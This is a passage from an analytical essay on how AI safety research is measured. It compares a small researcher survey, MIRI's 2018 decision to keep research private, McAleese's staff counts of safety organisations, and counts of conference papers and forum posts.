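Only 22 people took part, and some skipped questions. If 11 of 22 chose the forum, the true share among alignment researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%, even with a random sample. This sample wasn't random. Thibodeau and colleagues, who wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers, announced the survey in an online post, so regular forum readers were probably more likely to see it and respond. Thibodeau said of the result that it would be good to involve more academics.

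The question also covered only a primary platform, and someone who mainly writes forum posts may publish papers as well. The survey is good evidence that a substantial group of researchers relied on the forum in 2022, but it can't show what fraction of safety research appeared there.

Some answers support Juric and colleagues' worry about reinvention. One respondent wanted help finding out whether someone had already had the same idea under a different name. Another kept some notes on paper for security, which made them impossible to search.

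### Research withheld on purpose

The safety organisation MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private. Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that this was the default for its research overall.

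Juric and colleagues attributed the decision to security. Soares did worry that a better theory of how to build safe systems might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared such a theory to probability theory, which can't classify pictures of cats but was central to developing machine learning that can. But he also expected secrecy to speed up the research, because MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats and would no longer have to spend time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. Soares added that the field of AI had no suitable venue for a paper whose main achievement was to make a problem less confusing.

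Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. It also makes MIRI's output impossible to measure from outside. Soares mentioned having solved the original "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how a system could trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said only that a paper would come out soon, or at least eventually.

MIRI was too small for its unpublished research to make up a large part of the field. Stephen McAleese's 2025 list of safety organisations implies that about 130 people worked on technical safety in 2019, and puts ten of them at MIRI. The share could be larger in MIRI's specialities. Juric and colleagues suggested that decisions not to publish might help explain why they found so few papers on interruptibility and reward hacking. MIRI's nondisclosure policy can't explain much of that shortage, because it began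 in late 2018 and their data ended in 2019.

### Counting people instead of papers

McAleese's list can be used to check publication counts because it measures staff. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated how many full-time staff worked on safety at each. The estimates were based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, but McAleese described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

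After corrections, the technical list had 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in 2025 with 604 full-time staff. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, had 49 organisations and 500 staff. McAleese had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022.

Several commenters thought that the new totals were too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who work on safety full-time. The researcher also put the centre's technical staff at 18, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Another commenter said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30.

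A third commenter noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for earlier years upwards. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 analysis to more than 100 in the new one. If McAleese was still missing people at the same rate, the true technical total in 2025 would be between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that the new analysis included more organisations but also used a different model, so the revision was not entirely due to finding people who had been missed.

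Staff counts can also overstate how much relevant research an organization does. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 25 staff on the non-technical list, but someone who works there estimated that only about a quarter of its work in this area concerned the governance of transformative AI.

McAleese's list has about 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such a plane carries a few hundred passengers, so McAleese's figure for the companies may be low but is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

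Comparing the headcount with conference papers also shows how little governance work reaches the main conferences. Non-technical staff make up 45% of McAleese's total, but only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers in the BlueDot-funded conference count (1.1%) were mainly about policy and governance. Many of these staff are campaigners or civil servants, who wouldn't be expected to write papers. But in the first version of the list, organisations McAleese labelled research groups had 161 of the 489 non-technical staff, and their work must mostly appear elsewhere.

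### Why papers have grown faster than staff

McAleese's fitted curves show the number of technical staff growing by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. The number of safety papers at the main conferences has grown much faster, while the growth in ETO's broader counts is closer to that of staff. The annual rates below are averages over each period.

| What grew | Period | Total growth | Growth per year |
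|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, comparing McAleese's two estimates | 2022–2025 | 100% | 26% |
| Technical staff, from the 2025 list alone | 2022–2025 | about 50% | about 15% |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2022–2025 | 1,450% | 149% |
| ETO: safety articles with an American author | 2019–2024 | 66% | 11% |
| ETO: safety articles with a Chinese author | 2019–2024 | 365% | 36% |

The two staff rates differ because the 2025 list includes organisations that McAleese had not counted in 2022. The 2025 list also uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The curve therefore shows when organisations opened, weighted by their current size, and misses all hiring within them.

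The model gives about 50 technical staff for 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. An overestimate for 2015 would make later growth look too slow. Starting from 30 would raise the average growth rate over the next ten years from 28% to 35%. McAleese's growth rate for non-technical staff, about 30% a year, comes from a straight-line fit, but growth along a straight line is a smaller percentage every year.

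Better staff figures still wouldn't close the gap with conference papers, because many of the papers' authors don't work at safety organisations. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, about 16 times McAleese's figure for technical staff. Of these authors, 87% had only one paper in the collection. The keywords were broad, but the figures suggest that many people contribute to safety research occasionally without making it their job, and a headcount of safety organisations leaves them out.

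Outsiders can't account for the whole difference either. In the BlueDot-funded count, the number of papers with a verified link to a safety organisation or funder increased 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of technical staff on McAleese's list increased only about 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025. The two figures don't measure quite the same group, but a gap this large suggests that people connected to safety organisations now send more of their work to conferences. If so, some of the measured growth is research that might have appeared on a forum or a company blog in 2019. Recording where a sample of forum authors published each year would show how much.

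Counting staff instead of papers also changes whether safety seems to be catching up with the rest of AI. Safety's share of conference papers is rising, but one commenter estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than McAleese's figure for technical safety staff. By that estimate, safety is falling behind in staff.

### How the choice of outlet changes the field's history

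The difference between outlets is largest in the early years. Rohin Shah's *AI alignment 2018-19 review* covers public alignment work from 2019 and some from 2018. Shah chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300, even though the review mostly leaves out interpretability and adversarial examples. The BlueDot-funded researchers found nine safety papers at the three main conferences in 2019.

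| What was counted for 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 9 |
| Technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database | 92 |
| The same, with blog posts | 125 |
| Articles Shah had to choose from, including some from 2018 | about 500 |

The forums show an active research community by 2018 at the latest, and a predecessor site dates from about 2015 and a MIRI research agenda from 2014. Someone who relied on the conference series alone would conclude that the field hardly existed in 2019 and took off in 2024. That series also begins just after MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, so it misses both the institute's earlier work and what it later kept private.

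A history based on conference papers would focus on Google DeepMind, MATS and Mila, while one based on the forum would credit different people. Kirchner and colleagues found that Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were the forum's most frequent authors on the foundations of alignment. AI Alignment Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review* lists posts from 2019 that members had found useful and important, including work by Demski, Daniel Kokotajlo, Wei Dai and Matthew Barnett. Some of these posts discuss strategic questions, such as how often one organisation gains a technological lead of three years or more over its rivals. Strategy and forecasting was the main topic of only eight conference safety papers from 2019 to 2026, so a history based on conferences would leave out most of this discussion and its authors.

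### Whether posts and papers are comparable

Shah's 500 articles don't represent 55 times as much research as nine conference papers. Someone can write a forum post in an afternoon, while the planners of the alignment journal estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries. Some posts also announce or summarise papers, so adding the two totals would count some research twice.

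The journal's planners also write that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks expert review. An arbitrary post therefore shouldn't count as much as a conference paper, but this doesn't justify excluding every post, especially since the same planners describe conference reviewers as rushed and poorly motivated. A historian could count only posts that passed some test, such as receiving the two nominations needed to advance in the forum's 2019 review, or being cited in later papers. Either test would favour well-known authors, but it would exclude posts that nobody found useful.

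The planned journal could distort future counts. Its founders want to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to give each article a DOI, the standard identifier databases use to track publications. If researchers send it work they would once have posted on the Alignment Forum, databases will record more safety papers even if the amount of research stays the same.
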